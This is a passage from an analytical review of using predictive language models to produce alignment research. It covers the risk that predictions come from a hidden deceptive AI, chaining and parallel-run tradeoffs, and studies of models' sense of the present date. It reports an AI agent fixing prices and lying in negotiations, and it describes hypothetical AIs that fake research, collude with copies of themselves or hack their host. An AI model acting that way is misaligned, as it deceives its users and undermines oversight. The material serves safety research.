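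Other behaviour still looks like prediction. Given the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued with the technical details of a programming notebook instead of a poem, as though the sentence were an entry in the file. The trained model was apparently still predicting text to fit the kind of document those words might come from. But when given the beginning of a recipe for making anthrax, also without chat formatting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time.

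Several explanations fit these results. The model may have acquired preferences of its own. It may predict stories in which events tend to suit the Assistant, or it may give other characters some of the Assistant's traits. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter. They also cite studies that found internal features specific to post-trained models, which would be surprising if training only chose among existing predictions. In one study these were less than 1% of the features, but even so few could matter if they control refusals or determine which character answers.

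They illustrate the second possibility with a base model that can predict Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Suppose developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to predict an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions the Olympics. Bob would be telling the truth, but the system as a whole would withhold information it could give by predicting Alice. Similarly, a predicted researcher could be completely honest but lack relevant knowledge that the model has.

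### How much reinforcement learning changes

The conditioning hypothesis dates from a time when feedback training was a fairly light addition to a base model. Developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, which can create goal-directed behaviour without any human characters to imitate. For example, systems starting from random play have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no examples of human games.

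Marks and colleagues found conflicting evidence on how much language models learn from further training. In one 2025 study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training data, which suggests that further training mostly brings out existing abilities. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles appeared to gain new abilities. Training that adds abilities is harder to describe as selecting a condition, because no prompt could bring out an ability the base model lacks.

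Marks and colleagues expect much heavier training to make models less like their base models and to give them more chances to develop agency that doesn't belong to any persona. However, they hadn't noticed the persona view becoming less useful during 2025, when this training grew substantially. This is an informal impression from working with the models, and it concerns how well the view predicts an assistant's behaviour. The coin experiment suggests that an assistant can act very much like a human character while no longer giving accurate probabilities for anything else.

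### Research help from trained agents

Hudson compared predicting alignment researchers with OpenAI's plan at the time, which was to align an AI of roughly human ability and have it do the research. Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents studying weak supervisors follows the second approach, because it had the agents do research rather than continue a paper from a future Alignment Forum.

This arrangement avoids several difficulties of the older proposal. The agents know that they are AIs, so the prompt doesn't need to explain where a human author came from. They can run experiments, whereas a predictor has to guess the results. The users can also check a score, although in this case it only partly predicted how the method would work on full-size models.

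The experiment supports the critic's view that people would find trained models more useful than carefully conditioned ones. But it didn't compare the two, since nobody gave the same problem to an equally capable predictor of human researchers. It also can't show what will happen when the work becomes too hard to score. Users who ask for a complete theory of alignment might have to rely on its author's honesty, which is the situation that led Hubinger and colleagues to ask for human authors.

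Trained agents can be dishonest when they are trying to get a good result. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, when it had to run a simulated business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. An agent working for a high research score might have similar reasons to mislead its users, and a more believable prompt wouldn't remove them.

If the persona view is largely right, these agents are also an example of what the 2023 paper warned against, a predictor showing its users what an AI would do. Another commenter under Hudson's post still thought that a predictor reproducing the output of a deceptive AI was a "huge and important problem". Developers now have more influence over which AI the model predicts, because they can train that character directly instead of having to describe a world without AI. They still have to find out whether the character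 is honest or only appears honest while they are checking. Hudson has since worked on this side of the problem, with a method for giving AI agents goals that let people keep correcting them.

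## Whether many short steps are safer than one long one

People who still want to predict human researchers have to decide how to split up the work. Suppose they want five years' worth of research on detecting deception in AI systems. They could get it in four ways.

Users can ask a model in one long run to predict the research as it will stand in five years. In parallel runs, they ask for five separate one-year predictions, each on a different part of the problem, and none of the predicted researchers sees what the others found. In chaining, they ask for one year of research, put it into the next prompt as though it already existed, and repeat until they have five years. They can also read the first prediction, think about it, and write a new prompt that leaves out the predicted research.

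The choice matters most when each result depends on the one before. In a long run or a chain, the predicted researchers can build on earlier results. With parallel runs or fresh questions, the users have to connect the results themselves.

### Research that appears overnight

Chaining leaves little time in each run for anyone to build a dangerous AI, because no run covers more than a year, but it makes the second prompt less plausible. That prompt presents a year of predicted research as if it already existed today. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a year of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. The chance that a hidden AI was there from the start and faked everything stays about the same, so it becomes a more likely explanation for the research relative to honest work.

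Suppose the prior for a hidden AI is 1 in 10,000, and each import has a 1 in 100 chance of coming about naturally. Out of 100 million worlds, this many fit the prompt:

| Years of imported research | Natural worlds | Worlds with a hidden AI | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99,990,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 999,900 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 9,999 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 | 10,000 | 99% |

The last row gives the risk for the fourth run alone, and the three earlier runs carry their own risks. If the runs are independent, the chance that all four outputs come from natural worlds is about 0.5%.

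The table treats each import as a separate coincidence, which may be too pessimistic. Perhaps the predicted world's researchers started several years earlier than ours did, and this one unusual fact explains all the imports. If the first import has a natural probability of 1 in 100 and each later one has an even chance after that, the risk after three imports is only about 4%. Users would need some reason to expect the model to find such an explanation, and that explanation would have to cover research that cites work nobody else in that world has seen.

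Users could also keep the predicted dates, presenting the research predicted for 2027 as work from 2027 and asking what comes out in 2028. The research then doesn't seem to appear overnight, and conditioning on the model's own sample doesn't raise the risk of a hidden AI on average. Some samples make a hidden AI more likely and others make it less likely, but these changes cancel out if the model really drew the samples from its own distribution. However, this procedure is equivalent to one long prediction split into steps. By the fifth step, people in the predicted world have had five years in which they could have built a hidden AI.

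A single long run also feeds the model its own output, because a language model writes by choosing a short piece of text, adding it to the prompt and predicting the next piece. Hubinger and colleagues note that this is harmless if the model is better at writing realistic text than at recognising its own writing. They expect recognition to be easier, in which case a longer document gives the model more evidence that an AI is writing it.

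They also worry that a model with goals could choose its early predictions in a chain to make the later ones easier. Even a model that cared only about its current prediction might do this if it was unsure which prediction in the chain it was making, or if it was willing to cooperate with other copies of itself.

### When the model infers another predictor

The compounding stops if the model infers that another predictor produced the imported research. Suppose the model assigns a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to a world where somebody has used a predictor to obtain future research, and suppose such a world is consistent with any number of imports. After three imports, the model would assign a probability of about 91% to a predictor having produced the research, 9% to a hidden AI and 0.1% to people. Further imports would hardly change the probabilities for a predictor and a hidden AI.

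A 9% risk is better than 99%, but the remaining 91% of cases aren't safe. In those, the model would be predicting the output of another predictor, whose users had to choose conditions of their own. If they also chained their runs, their predictor may have been imitating a hidden AI. If half of its research came from one, the total risk would be 9% plus half of 91%, or about 55%.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe predictors that predict other predictors, until the sequence ends with a future AI with its own goals. They think specifying in the condition a fairly safe way of building AI would help most in this case, since it gives users some influence over the AI at the end of the sequence.

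### Writing a fresh question

A fresh question avoids Jermyn's worry about self-fulfilling predictions because it doesn't require the predicted people to consult the model. The argument about improbable imports doesn't apply either, provided the question doesn't present the imported work as already existing. For example, if a predicted post reports that deception probes stop working when the model switches to another language, the users could title their next prompt "Do deception probes work across languages?" Plenty of people might ask this without having seen the post. If such a question has an even chance of appearing naturally and the prior for a hidden AI is again 1 in 10,000, the risk is about 0.02% per run. Ten independent runs bring the total to about 0.2%.

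But a question can depend on research it doesn't quote. "Why does the standard correction fix deception probes in Finnish but not in Korean?" presupposes that somebody has found the problem, developed a correction and tested it in both languages. If no one has, the question is almost as improbable as the full paper would be.

The safer question is also less useful, because the predicted researchers have to rediscover the language problem before they can go beyond it. Still, pointing them in the right direction may save a lot of time. james.lucassen and evhub suggest using hindsight to do this. If people learn that one research agenda failed, that another would have succeeded, and that researchers could easily have chosen the successful one, then a world where they did choose it is only slightly unusual. They warn that this still carries some risk if nobody was likely to have had the idea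 without hindsight.

If the first answer came from a hidden AI, that AI would have influenced what the users asked next, even if the question looked harmless, so reading the answers doesn't protect them. Users should therefore test a predicted result themselves before basing their next question on it. This is feasible for a claim about probes but much harder for a theory of alignment.

Another option is to publish the predicted research before the next run. The condition would then be true, but a model could still rate so much good work in so little time as improbable. Hubinger and colleagues describe unusual actions based on predictions as using up a "weirdness commons". Each one slightly raises the probability that a model with evidence of it will assign to a manipulative AI, even if a harmless predictor remains the likelier explanation. This limits how strange the conditions in later runs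 can be, so they recommend a few actions with broad effects over many with narrow ones. Releasing the research gradually would look less odd but would lose some of the time the prediction saved.

### Why most factored cognition is ruled out

The problem with chaining also affects factored cognition, a family of proposals in which someone splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to other people or models, and combines their answers. In an idealised version called HCH, a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies.

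One commenter under *Conditioning Generative Models* suggested running HCH on the predictor. The commenter thought predicted researchers would want to make predictions too, and could do so as long as they asked only about smaller parts of the problem. This would also avoid the improbable histories in Jermyn's plan. Jermyn replied that people in a world able to run HCH would probably not restrict computing power carefully enough, and that somebody else's unsafe AI would take over, so he preferred a world without the chips.

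Hubinger and colleagues think most factored cognition can't be used with predictors, for a different reason. In the usual design, the answers to the easier questions go into the prompt for the harder one. That prompt therefore contains several finished pieces of research that nobody had time to do. Parallel runs avoid this only because people combine the answers outside the model.

In some versions, developers also train the model on the results. In imitative amplification, a person answers questions with the help of many copies of a model, developers train a new model to imitate those answers, and the person repeats the process with the new model. This explicitly teaches the model that its data includes AI-generated text, so the model becomes more likely to predict an AI author.

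Amplification might still work if a model anticipates the final result of the whole procedure and gives that answer early, because users would just get the same answer sooner. But if a model at any stage starts to predict a hidden AI, every later model that tries to anticipate the result will predict that AI too.

Early predictions could also change the result. If people always split questions into strictly smaller ones, the procedure should have only one possible outcome. For example, someone can add a thousand numbers by having two copies add five hundred each, and so on down to single sums. But suppose someone checks a proof by asking what an expert would conclude, and the copy playing the expert asks whether the proof is correct. Both "yes" and "no" are then consistent answers, and whichever the early models give may become permanent. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that people could always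 avoid such loops, and these loops would bring back the problem of self-fulfilling predictions.

### A plan in two parts

Users who can keep two parts of a plan separate still have to decide whether to predict both in one run. james.lucassen and evhub consider a plan with two steps, which would succeed naturally with probabilities x1 and x2. As in the calculation for a single run, n is the probability of a natural world before any condition is applied, and only predictions from natural worlds succeed.

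If users condition on both steps in one run, their chance of success is:

Together = n·x1·x2 / (n·x1·x2 + 1 − n)

If they use one run for each step, both runs have to come from natural worlds:

Separately = [n·x1 / (n·x1 + 1 − n)] × [n·x2 / (n·x2 + 1 − n)]

They could also carry out one step in reality and predict the other, or carry out both. With n = 0.9, the chances of success are as follows:

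| Natural chance of each step | Predict together | Predict separately | Carry out the easier step, predict the other | Carry out both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.448 | 0.422 | 0.426 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.669 | 0.409 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.224 | 0.047 | 0.01 |
| 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.896 | 0.807 | 0.880 | 0.960 |

Separate runs are best when both steps are hard. In a single run, the two small probabilities of success are multiplied, and the product is so low compared with the prior for a hidden AI that almost all the worlds that remain contain one. But separate runs give a hidden AI two chances to appear, and this added risk outweighs the benefit when at least one step is fairly easy. If both steps are very likely to succeed anyway, it is better for people to carry them out themselves.

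To find where the order changes, set "together" greater than "separately", cancel n·x1·x2 from both sides and multiply out the denominators:

(n·x1 + 1 − n)(n·x2 + 1 − n) > n(n·x1·x2 + 1 − n)

The term n²·x1·x2 appears on both sides and drops out. Dividing the rest by 1 − n leaves n(x1 + x2) + 1 − n > n, which rearranges to:

x1 + x2 > 2 − 1/n

With n = 0.9, the limit on the right-hand side is about 0.89. Steps of 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1, which is above the limit, so users should predict them together. Two steps of 0.1 add up to 0.2, so users should predict them separately. As n approaches 1, so does the limit. At n = 0.5 or below, one run is always better than two, because a hidden AI is already so likely that a second run adds more risk than it can remove.

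The formulas also show that predicting both steps together is always at least as good as predicting one and carrying out the other, even though asking the model for only half of the answer seems safer. This is because people may fail at the half they do themselves, whereas conditioning on both halves succeeding selects only worlds where nobody failed. As in the single-run comparison, the result holds only if failure is a total loss and the users can't try their half again.

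All of this assumes that the two steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the other. Suppose two steps each have a natural chance of 0.1 but nearly always succeed together, with a joint probability of 0.08. Predicting them together then succeeds with probability 0.42, rather than the 0.083 in the table. The formula for separate runs also assumes that the runs are independent and that the chances don't change with time.

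Chaining combines the drawbacks of making separate runs and predicting both steps at once. If each of two steps has probability 0.1, the first run comes from a natural world with probability 0.474. The second run conditions on both the first result and the success of the second step, so its probability is at most 0.083, the same as for predicting both steps together. The chance that both runs come from natural worlds is therefore about 0.04. Two separate runs have a much better chance, but users can make them only if they can ask for the second result without supplying the first.

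### AI that somebody builds during the run

The two-part formulas account only for a hidden AI that exists at the start, but a longer run also leaves more time for somebody to build one. If the risk of that were 2% a year, for illustration, it would be 9.6% over five years.

If the chance of a new hidden AI appearing is 2% every year, five independent one-year runs carry the same total risk as one five-year run, 9.6%. Dividing the time doesn't reduce this risk, and a single bad output may be enough for a disaster.

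Short runs have an advantage if later years are more dangerous. Suppose the chance that somebody builds a hidden AI is 1% in the first year and doubles every year, reaching 16% in the fifth. One five-year run then carries a risk of 28%, while five runs that each cover only the first year carry a total risk of 4.9%. Most people who fear advanced AI expect the yearly risk to rise, because they think the necessary technology is improving quickly.

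Very short runs have a cost too, since every run adds another chance that a hidden AI already exists and has faked the condition. James.lucassen and evhub therefore recommend getting as much work as possible out of each run before the chance of a new AI becomes serious. Suppose users need twelve years' worth of research that they can divide however they like. Each run has a 3% risk from an AI that already exists, and the yearly chance of a new one again starts at 1% and doubles. The total risk is lowest for two-year runs:

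| Length of each run | Number of runs | Chance of at least one bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 38% |
| 2 years | 6 | 31% |
| 3 years | 4 | 33% |
| 4 years | 3 | 43% |
| 6 years | 2 | 77% |

If the risk from an existing AI were smaller, one-year runs would be best. The best length depends on which of the two dangers is greater, so the general advice to keep runs short is incomplete.

The number of runs worth making also depends on how much time people have left in reality. The post by james.lucassen and evhub gives an example in which researchers expect to solve alignment in 35 years and expect dangerous AI in 25, with a standard deviation of 5 years for each. If the two dates are independent, the researchers have about an 8% chance of finishing first. Predictions that saved them five years would raise this to 24%, so they could accept a risk of up to about 67% and still improve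 their overall chance of success. If they had already saved twenty years, their chance would be 92%. Saving another five would raise it only to 98%, which would justify a risk of at most about 6%.

If several developers have predictors, the most pessimistic group may therefore make dangerous predictions that the others consider unnecessary.

### A hundred parallel runs

If each run has a 1% risk and the runs are independent, a hundred of them have a 63% chance of producing at least one bad output. More generally, a risk of p per run produces, on average, one bad output in every 1/p runs. Large-scale parallel research would therefore require a far lower risk per run than a single prediction would.

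The risks of the hundred runs may not be independent. Suppose the model is certain either that hidden AIs exist or that they don't, and the users give the first a 1% chance. Then either all hundred runs are bad or none are, so the total risk is still 1%.

In practice, the correlation would probably be partial. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the model assigns each run a risk of 0.01%, and a 1% chance that it assigns each run a risk of 99%. For the users, a single run has a risk of about 1%, as before. But a hundred runs have a total risk of only about 2%, because most of the uncertainty is about the model's beliefs rather than what it will sample.

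Runs are more correlated when the model has much more information about the world than its users do. Starting the runs from the same date and using similar conditions also increases the correlation, because the same facts then determine whether each run contains a hidden AI. But similar prompts don't correlate the runs when the model's own prediction is uncertain. A model that assigns a 1% probability to a hidden AI will include one in about 1% of its samples. I expect this to be the usual case for an AI that somebody builds during the run, because even a very good model can't predict exactly how a future project will turn out.

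A hidden AI could also reduce the correlation on purpose. James.lucassen and evhub note that an AI would keep the model uncertain by leaving no traces on the internet. This wouldn't raise the average risk of a run, but it would spread the bad outputs across more sets of runs. They consider it an important open question how certain a model could become about an AI that tries to hide while arranging events to fit the condition.

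Correlation makes early results informative. In the example with partial correlation, users who could confirm that their first output was safe would lower the risk of the next run from about 1% to 0.02%, because they would have almost ruled out the dangerous version of the model's beliefs. But they would have to confirm this before the next run, and a subtle flaw in a research paper might stay hidden for years.

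Hubinger and colleagues also suggest putting the same question to several similar runs and taking a majority vote. With three independent runs at 1% risk each, the chance that at least two are bad is about 0.03%. Voting works best when the runs are independent, whereas dividing up research is safest when they are correlated. Voting also requires answers that people can compare, such as a yes or no, and it works only if a single bad output can do no harm before the vote. As an example of such harm, Hubinger and colleagues describe a predicted AI that tries to hack the computers running the model.

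### Which problems can be divided

Parallel runs are useful only if people can state the parts of a problem in advance. Testing a deception probe on twenty models is easy to divide because no test depends on another's result, and so is looking for counterexamples to a proposed theory. A proof is hard to divide if nobody can state the second lemma until somebody has found the first. A hundred one-year predictions of that work might produce a hundred versions of the first lemma.

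Hubinger and colleagues suggest that, instead of dividing alignment into parts themselves, users could condition on researchers having published a promising way to do it. This asks the model for less than a full solution, but the predicted researchers might conclude that the problem can't be divided.

A division of the problem that suits people may also suit the model badly, because a model reasoning step by step does best when the steps match its own strengths, which may differ a lot from a human's. Users could condition on a researcher who shares those strengths, but such a researcher would look suspiciously like an AI. They could instead have a predicted human divide the problem for an AI to solve, but then the predicted world has to contain AIs. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for the usefulness of predictors.

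james.lucassen and evhub leave open how to connect several runs at an acceptable risk when the research is sequential. New questions can carry over a sense of direction, and people can check some results and publish them, but neither method passes on everything the predicted researchers learned. A longer run avoids that loss but gives somebody more time to build a hidden AI.

### What would settle the dispute

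Part of the disagreement is about how models respond to their own output, which people can measure. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues listed several open problems, including how chaining prompts changes the probability a model gives to the statement "this was written by an AI".

A useful version of this test would show a base model one, two and then three years of its own predicted research, dated either today or in the later years it was predicted for. Real posts of similar length would be the comparison. If the odds the model gave to an AI author rose by a similar factor with every import, but only when the work carried today's date, that would strongly support the argument against chaining. A jump after the first import followed by little change would suggest that the model was using one explanation for all the imports, perhaps that they came from another predictor. If the dates made no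 difference, the model might just be recognising its own style.

The test wouldn't show whether the inferred AI was deceptive. Users would need the model's probability of a hidden AI to judge that and to judge how correlated the runs are, if anybody can measure that probability safely. A value very close to 0 or 1 would mean that the runs are either all safe or all unsafe, while a steady 1% would mean that a hundred runs are far more dangerous than one.

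Experiments on models can't determine how much of alignment research has to happen in sequence, but people could learn something about this by giving separate teams parts of a current problem, forbidding contact between them, and comparing their progress with that of a team that shares its results. If the separate teams did nearly as well, short parallel runs would lose little progress. If they kept getting stuck on questions another team had already answered, users would have to choose between slower progress and a longer, riskier prediction.

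## Whether models take a stated date at its word

A prompt dated 9 March 2027 is supposed to make a model predict what somebody will write on that day. But the model could instead predict a text that somebody wrote earlier and set in 2027, such as a short story or a forecast. Short horizons and present-day anchoring both depend on the model making the first kind of prediction.

The training data suggests that a document with a future date was really written earlier. People wrote all of the data before the knowledge cutoff, so any document in it with a later date is fiction, a forecast or a mistake. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model shown a full solution to alignment might assign a higher probability to somebody having just produced one than to a text from the future having entered its data.

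There is also a case for the first kind. Training data covers many years, and developers may train a model on text from 2021 and then fine-tune it on text from 2022, so the model can't infer with certainty when data collection ended.

Suppose a model predicts that two in every million documents are older texts falsely dated March 2027, and that a thousand more would be genuine documents from that month if its developers were still collecting text then. If the model assigns a 5% probability to the developers still collecting text, a document with that date is about 96% likely to be genuine. If it assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000, the document is only about 5% likely to be genuine. The same prompt can therefore lead the model to predict either a genuine document from March 2027 or an older text with a false date, depending on what it has inferred about its developers' habits.

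### How the risk changes

If the model predicts a present-day text with a false date, the prediction doesn't reach into the future at all. This makes modest requests slightly safer, because nobody has time to build a hidden AI before the text is written. But the users also gain no time, because they get only what somebody could already have written.

Larger requests become more dangerous. In an earlier example, a useful partial result had an even chance of appearing naturally within a year. The risk from a hidden AI that already existed was about 0.2%, and the chance that somebody would build one during the year raised the total to about 2%. If the model instead assumes that the result already exists, the chance that it appeared naturally might be only 1 in 100. With the same prior of 0.001, the risk is then about 9%, even though nobody has had time to build a new AI. Fiction also becomes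 a much more likely explanation.

Hubinger and colleagues don't take a position on which kind of prediction is better. They mention developers could make a surprising present more believable by removing whatever contradicts it from the training data, but the model might then just learn to predict the filter's output.

### The tests of text-davinci-002

Their own evidence from 2023 was informal. GPT-3.5 seemed to write as someone living at the time, even when they explicitly asked for something else. For example, it tended to use "today" to mean the actual present instead of the future date in the prompt.

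They also showed text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, excerpts from newspaper articles and asked it whether they were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, including articles with no obvious clues to when they were written.

But the pattern was erratic. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections in odd-numbered years, when there are no midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. It clearly wasn't checking dates against the content carefully, so its rejections are weak evidence of how it would continue a dated text. Hubinger and colleagues only "weakly believe" that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. They also withdrew their own example of a future date improving a prompt because of these tests.

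### Training in date order and labelling the date

They suggest two ways to train a model that does predict the future. The first is to show it the training data in chronological order, so that it always has to predict something later than what it has already seen. Predicting next month's posts would then be the same kind of task as those it was trained on.

The weakness is that the model gets little training in predicting across long gaps between dates. If the data moves forward a minute at a time, the model is trained many times to predict the next minute but never to predict the next five years. If developers leave long gaps, there are only a few examples to train on, since thirty years of data contain only six separate five-year steps. Hubinger and colleagues hope that developers could gradually extend a model that is reliable over short intervals to longer ones, but they think it less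 likely that the model would be reliable over long intervals without further work.

The other remedy is to label every training document with its true date and web address. Users could then write a future date in the label, where dates were always accurate during training, instead of in the text, where they can be false. Developers would put the labels at random points in the documents, with the date and address in random order. This would also let users insert an empty label anywhere in a text and see which date the model fills in.

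Labels can be wrong, though, and a model that has seen errors may suspect another when it reads a date after its cutoff. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit to keeping the labels in the training data as accurate as possible, and to make this obvious to the model. Users could still write false labels in their prompts, as long as none of them entered the training data. This would be hard to guarantee if people published their prompts and a later model learned from them.

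### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used a more careful method to find out what year a model assumes it is. They gave models the opening "In 1960 there" and looked at the next word. "Was" implies that 1960 is in the past, while "will" implies that it is in the future. By varying the year, they found the point where the model stops preferring the past tense. They also asked models directly for the current year.

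In 13 base models, the year implied by the grammar differed from the actual training cutoff by about ten months on average. The grammar of a base model's text therefore implies a fairly clear present date, close to the end of its training data. Base models are much less consistent when asked to name the year. Before any further training, the small model OLMo2-1B gave answers averaging 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts.

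The researchers then told post-trained models what year it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. They tried every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained with such instructions named the right year 94.6% of the time, but its grammar matched the year only 1.7% of the time. Other models gave similar results:

| Model | Names the year it was told | Grammar matches that year |
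|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in the data they used to teach OLMo2-1B to follow instructions. The trained model said it was 2223 but used verbs as though it were 2022. Directly editing the model's internal numbers shifted its verb use to within six years of the target year in all eight attempts, but the edited models still named 2022 or 2023 as the current year.

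Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reports similar behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly gave the date as 15 January 2026 but denied that 2027 was next year, then corrected itself. ChatGPT made the same mistake, while Gemini 3 answered correctly.

These results suggest that a date in a prompt may change a model's statements about the time without changing the standpoint it writes from. We would expect the same of a present-day text with a false date. But the experiment used a bare instruction rather than a document with a date, an author and a publisher, and the models were far smaller than the best available. Qwen3.5-27B did much better than the smaller Qwen models, but the Gemma models did not show the same improvement with size.

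### Writing as if from 1913

Longer texts show how well a model can write as if from another period. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year of publication, and asked it to continue in the same style. They trained a second model to estimate when a text was written and used its estimates to judge the continuations.

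The judge's date estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for the real books and in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's continuations. The researchers measured the difference with a score that is 0 when two sets of estimates match. GPT-4o scored 0.310 after seeing one period passage and 0.350 after seeing twenty, so more evidence of the period didn't help. A much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 scored 0.006.

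Fine-tuning worked far better than prompting. After training on about two thousand passages from the period, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002. People were harder to fool. In another test, Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 answers from period books, then asked experts to pick the real period answer to each question from four options. The experts chose the real one 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30%, ordinary GPT-4o's 10% and ordinary GPT-4o-mini's 4%.

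Depending on the model, up to 20% of answers also contained disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with x as of 1914". Nobody in 1914 would have written that, so these answers are clearly present-day texts presented as if from 1914. But they come from assistants following an instruction, and a base model continuing the same page might do better.

Training can change the period a model assumes it is in, even if the training data mentions no date. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained on outdated bird names began to answer as though it were living in the 19th century. This fits the view of models as predictors, because an old bird name is evidence of when the writer lived.

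Developers could easily cause such a change by accident. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find 6,575 ordinary-looking training datasets with unexpected side effects of many kinds. In 63% of trials on a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers picked out a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 50% for guessing. A team that fine-tuned a predictor on old research papers might therefore unknowingly change the date that the predictor assumes.

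### Asking a model to forget

Users may also want to date a prompt before the model's cutoff. If a prompt dated 2015 made the model predict text from 2015, that text's author would almost certainly be human, and nobody would have to train a model only on old text. But the model would have to ignore everything it had learned about later years.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether a prompt could make three models answer as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. They counted a success when the answer moved towards what people would have said then. Of the questions, 675 were directly about facts that had changed, such as who the US president was. Another 303 were about the meaning of words such as "TikTok", which in 2010 would have suggested a ticking clock. The last 689 were about the indirect effects of later events. For example, a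 model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 had not yet happened.

The models succeeded on about 82.5% of the factual questions and 70% of the words, but only 19.2% of the indirect questions. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 reached about 70% and OpenAI's o3 about 50%.

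In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved on this by having the model first restate its supposed cutoff in a short sentence. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on the indirect questions from 57% to 77%. The 57% is much higher than the 14% GPT-4o scored with the same instruction in the earlier study, partly because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models could answer correctly without a cutoff. The improvement is therefore meaningful only within their study.

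Asking GPT-4o to think step by step instead halved its success rate, to 29%. Asai and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning brings up later events that the model is supposed to ignore. It is unclear why the reasoning models in the earlier study didn't have this problem.

They also wrote a test with 900 historical events from the 13th century onwards. For each event, the model had to assume a cutoff up to nine years earlier and say whether the event had ever occurred. Llama 3.3 averaged 72% with the basic instruction and 89.5% when it first restated its cutoff and recalled a relevant fact from before that date. But the right answer was always "no", so a model that had merely become more inclined to say "no" would also have scored higher.

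Indirect knowledge matters most for predicting research. A model asked for a 2015 paper can easily avoid mentioning ChatGPT but may choose a question that only seemed important after ChatGPT appeared, or dismiss a method because it later failed. Users might welcome this hindsight, but the predicted author would no longer be a plausible researcher from 2015, and the date would no longer be evidence that a human wrote the paper.

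### When the true date looks false

A model can also reject a correct date. In April 2025, a user of Google's developer forum reported in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that the model had attributed a 2025 timestamp to a computer clock that somebody had set forward.

Its successor, Gemini 3, had the same problem. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, tried the model the day before its release on 18 November 2025. Its training data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it accused Karpathy of trickery, then apologised once it could look things up.

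Models with internet access can still treat the current date as doubtful. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from 2026, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro produced before answering questions about current events. When a search returned 2026 news about the US government, the model wrote that the news "screams alternate reality or satire". It also considered whether the clock was wrong, whether it was being asked for predictions, and whether it was being tested. When asked which language models were the most advanced, it treated the names of real models as speculation. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so someone who read only those would have missed most of this doubt.

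Other systems have rejected true news. *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* (Marcus, 2026) describes how an editor at *Wired* asked several chatbots in January 2026 about the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT and Perplexity denied that it had happened, and Perplexity suggested that the reports came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's model answered correctly, and a few hours later ChatGPT no longer made the mistake. Marcus blames the errors on the way language models are tied to the time of their training.

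These are individual cases, and people are more likely to share a strange answer than a normal one. They also involve assistants, which may have learned to treat odd claims from users as doubtful. Still, they expose a problem with present-day anchoring. True details barely lower a prompt's probability, but only if the model has learned that they are true. For a model trained a year earlier, the real present is one of many possible futures, and an accurate account of a surprising year may look more like satire than a cautious invention would.

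An unexpected election result is about as likely in a world with a hidden AI as in one without, unless the AI had some reason to arrange it, so it isn't automatically evidence of one. Unexpected progress in AI does make a hidden AI more plausible, so an honest prompt from late 2026 that mentions how much code AI now writes could raise the risk more than one that leaves it out.

The model also has to predict further ahead than its users do. A post dated 9 March 2027 is five months away for users in October 2026, but 26 months past the end of the model's data if that data ends in January 2025. If the model assigns a 10% chance each year to somebody building a hidden AI, the risk is about 4% over five months but 20% over 26. The users know more about the months that have already passed, but this helps only if the model's predictions take their evidence into account.

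Continuing to train the model on recent text would be the most direct fix, because its training data would then cover the past year, instead of the prompt merely claiming that the year has passed. Otherwise, users can choose a source that was well known before the cutoff and leave out recent news that the request doesn't need. For a base model, they can use the verb test to estimate the date it treats as the present and measure the horizon from that date.

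### How to tell a future text from a present one

An experiment has to find out whether a stated date makes a model predict text really written at that date or earlier text that pretends to be from then. Checking that the model's text fits the date isn't enough, because a clever writer in 2024 who pretends to be writing in 2026 will also make people two years older and mention the right elections.

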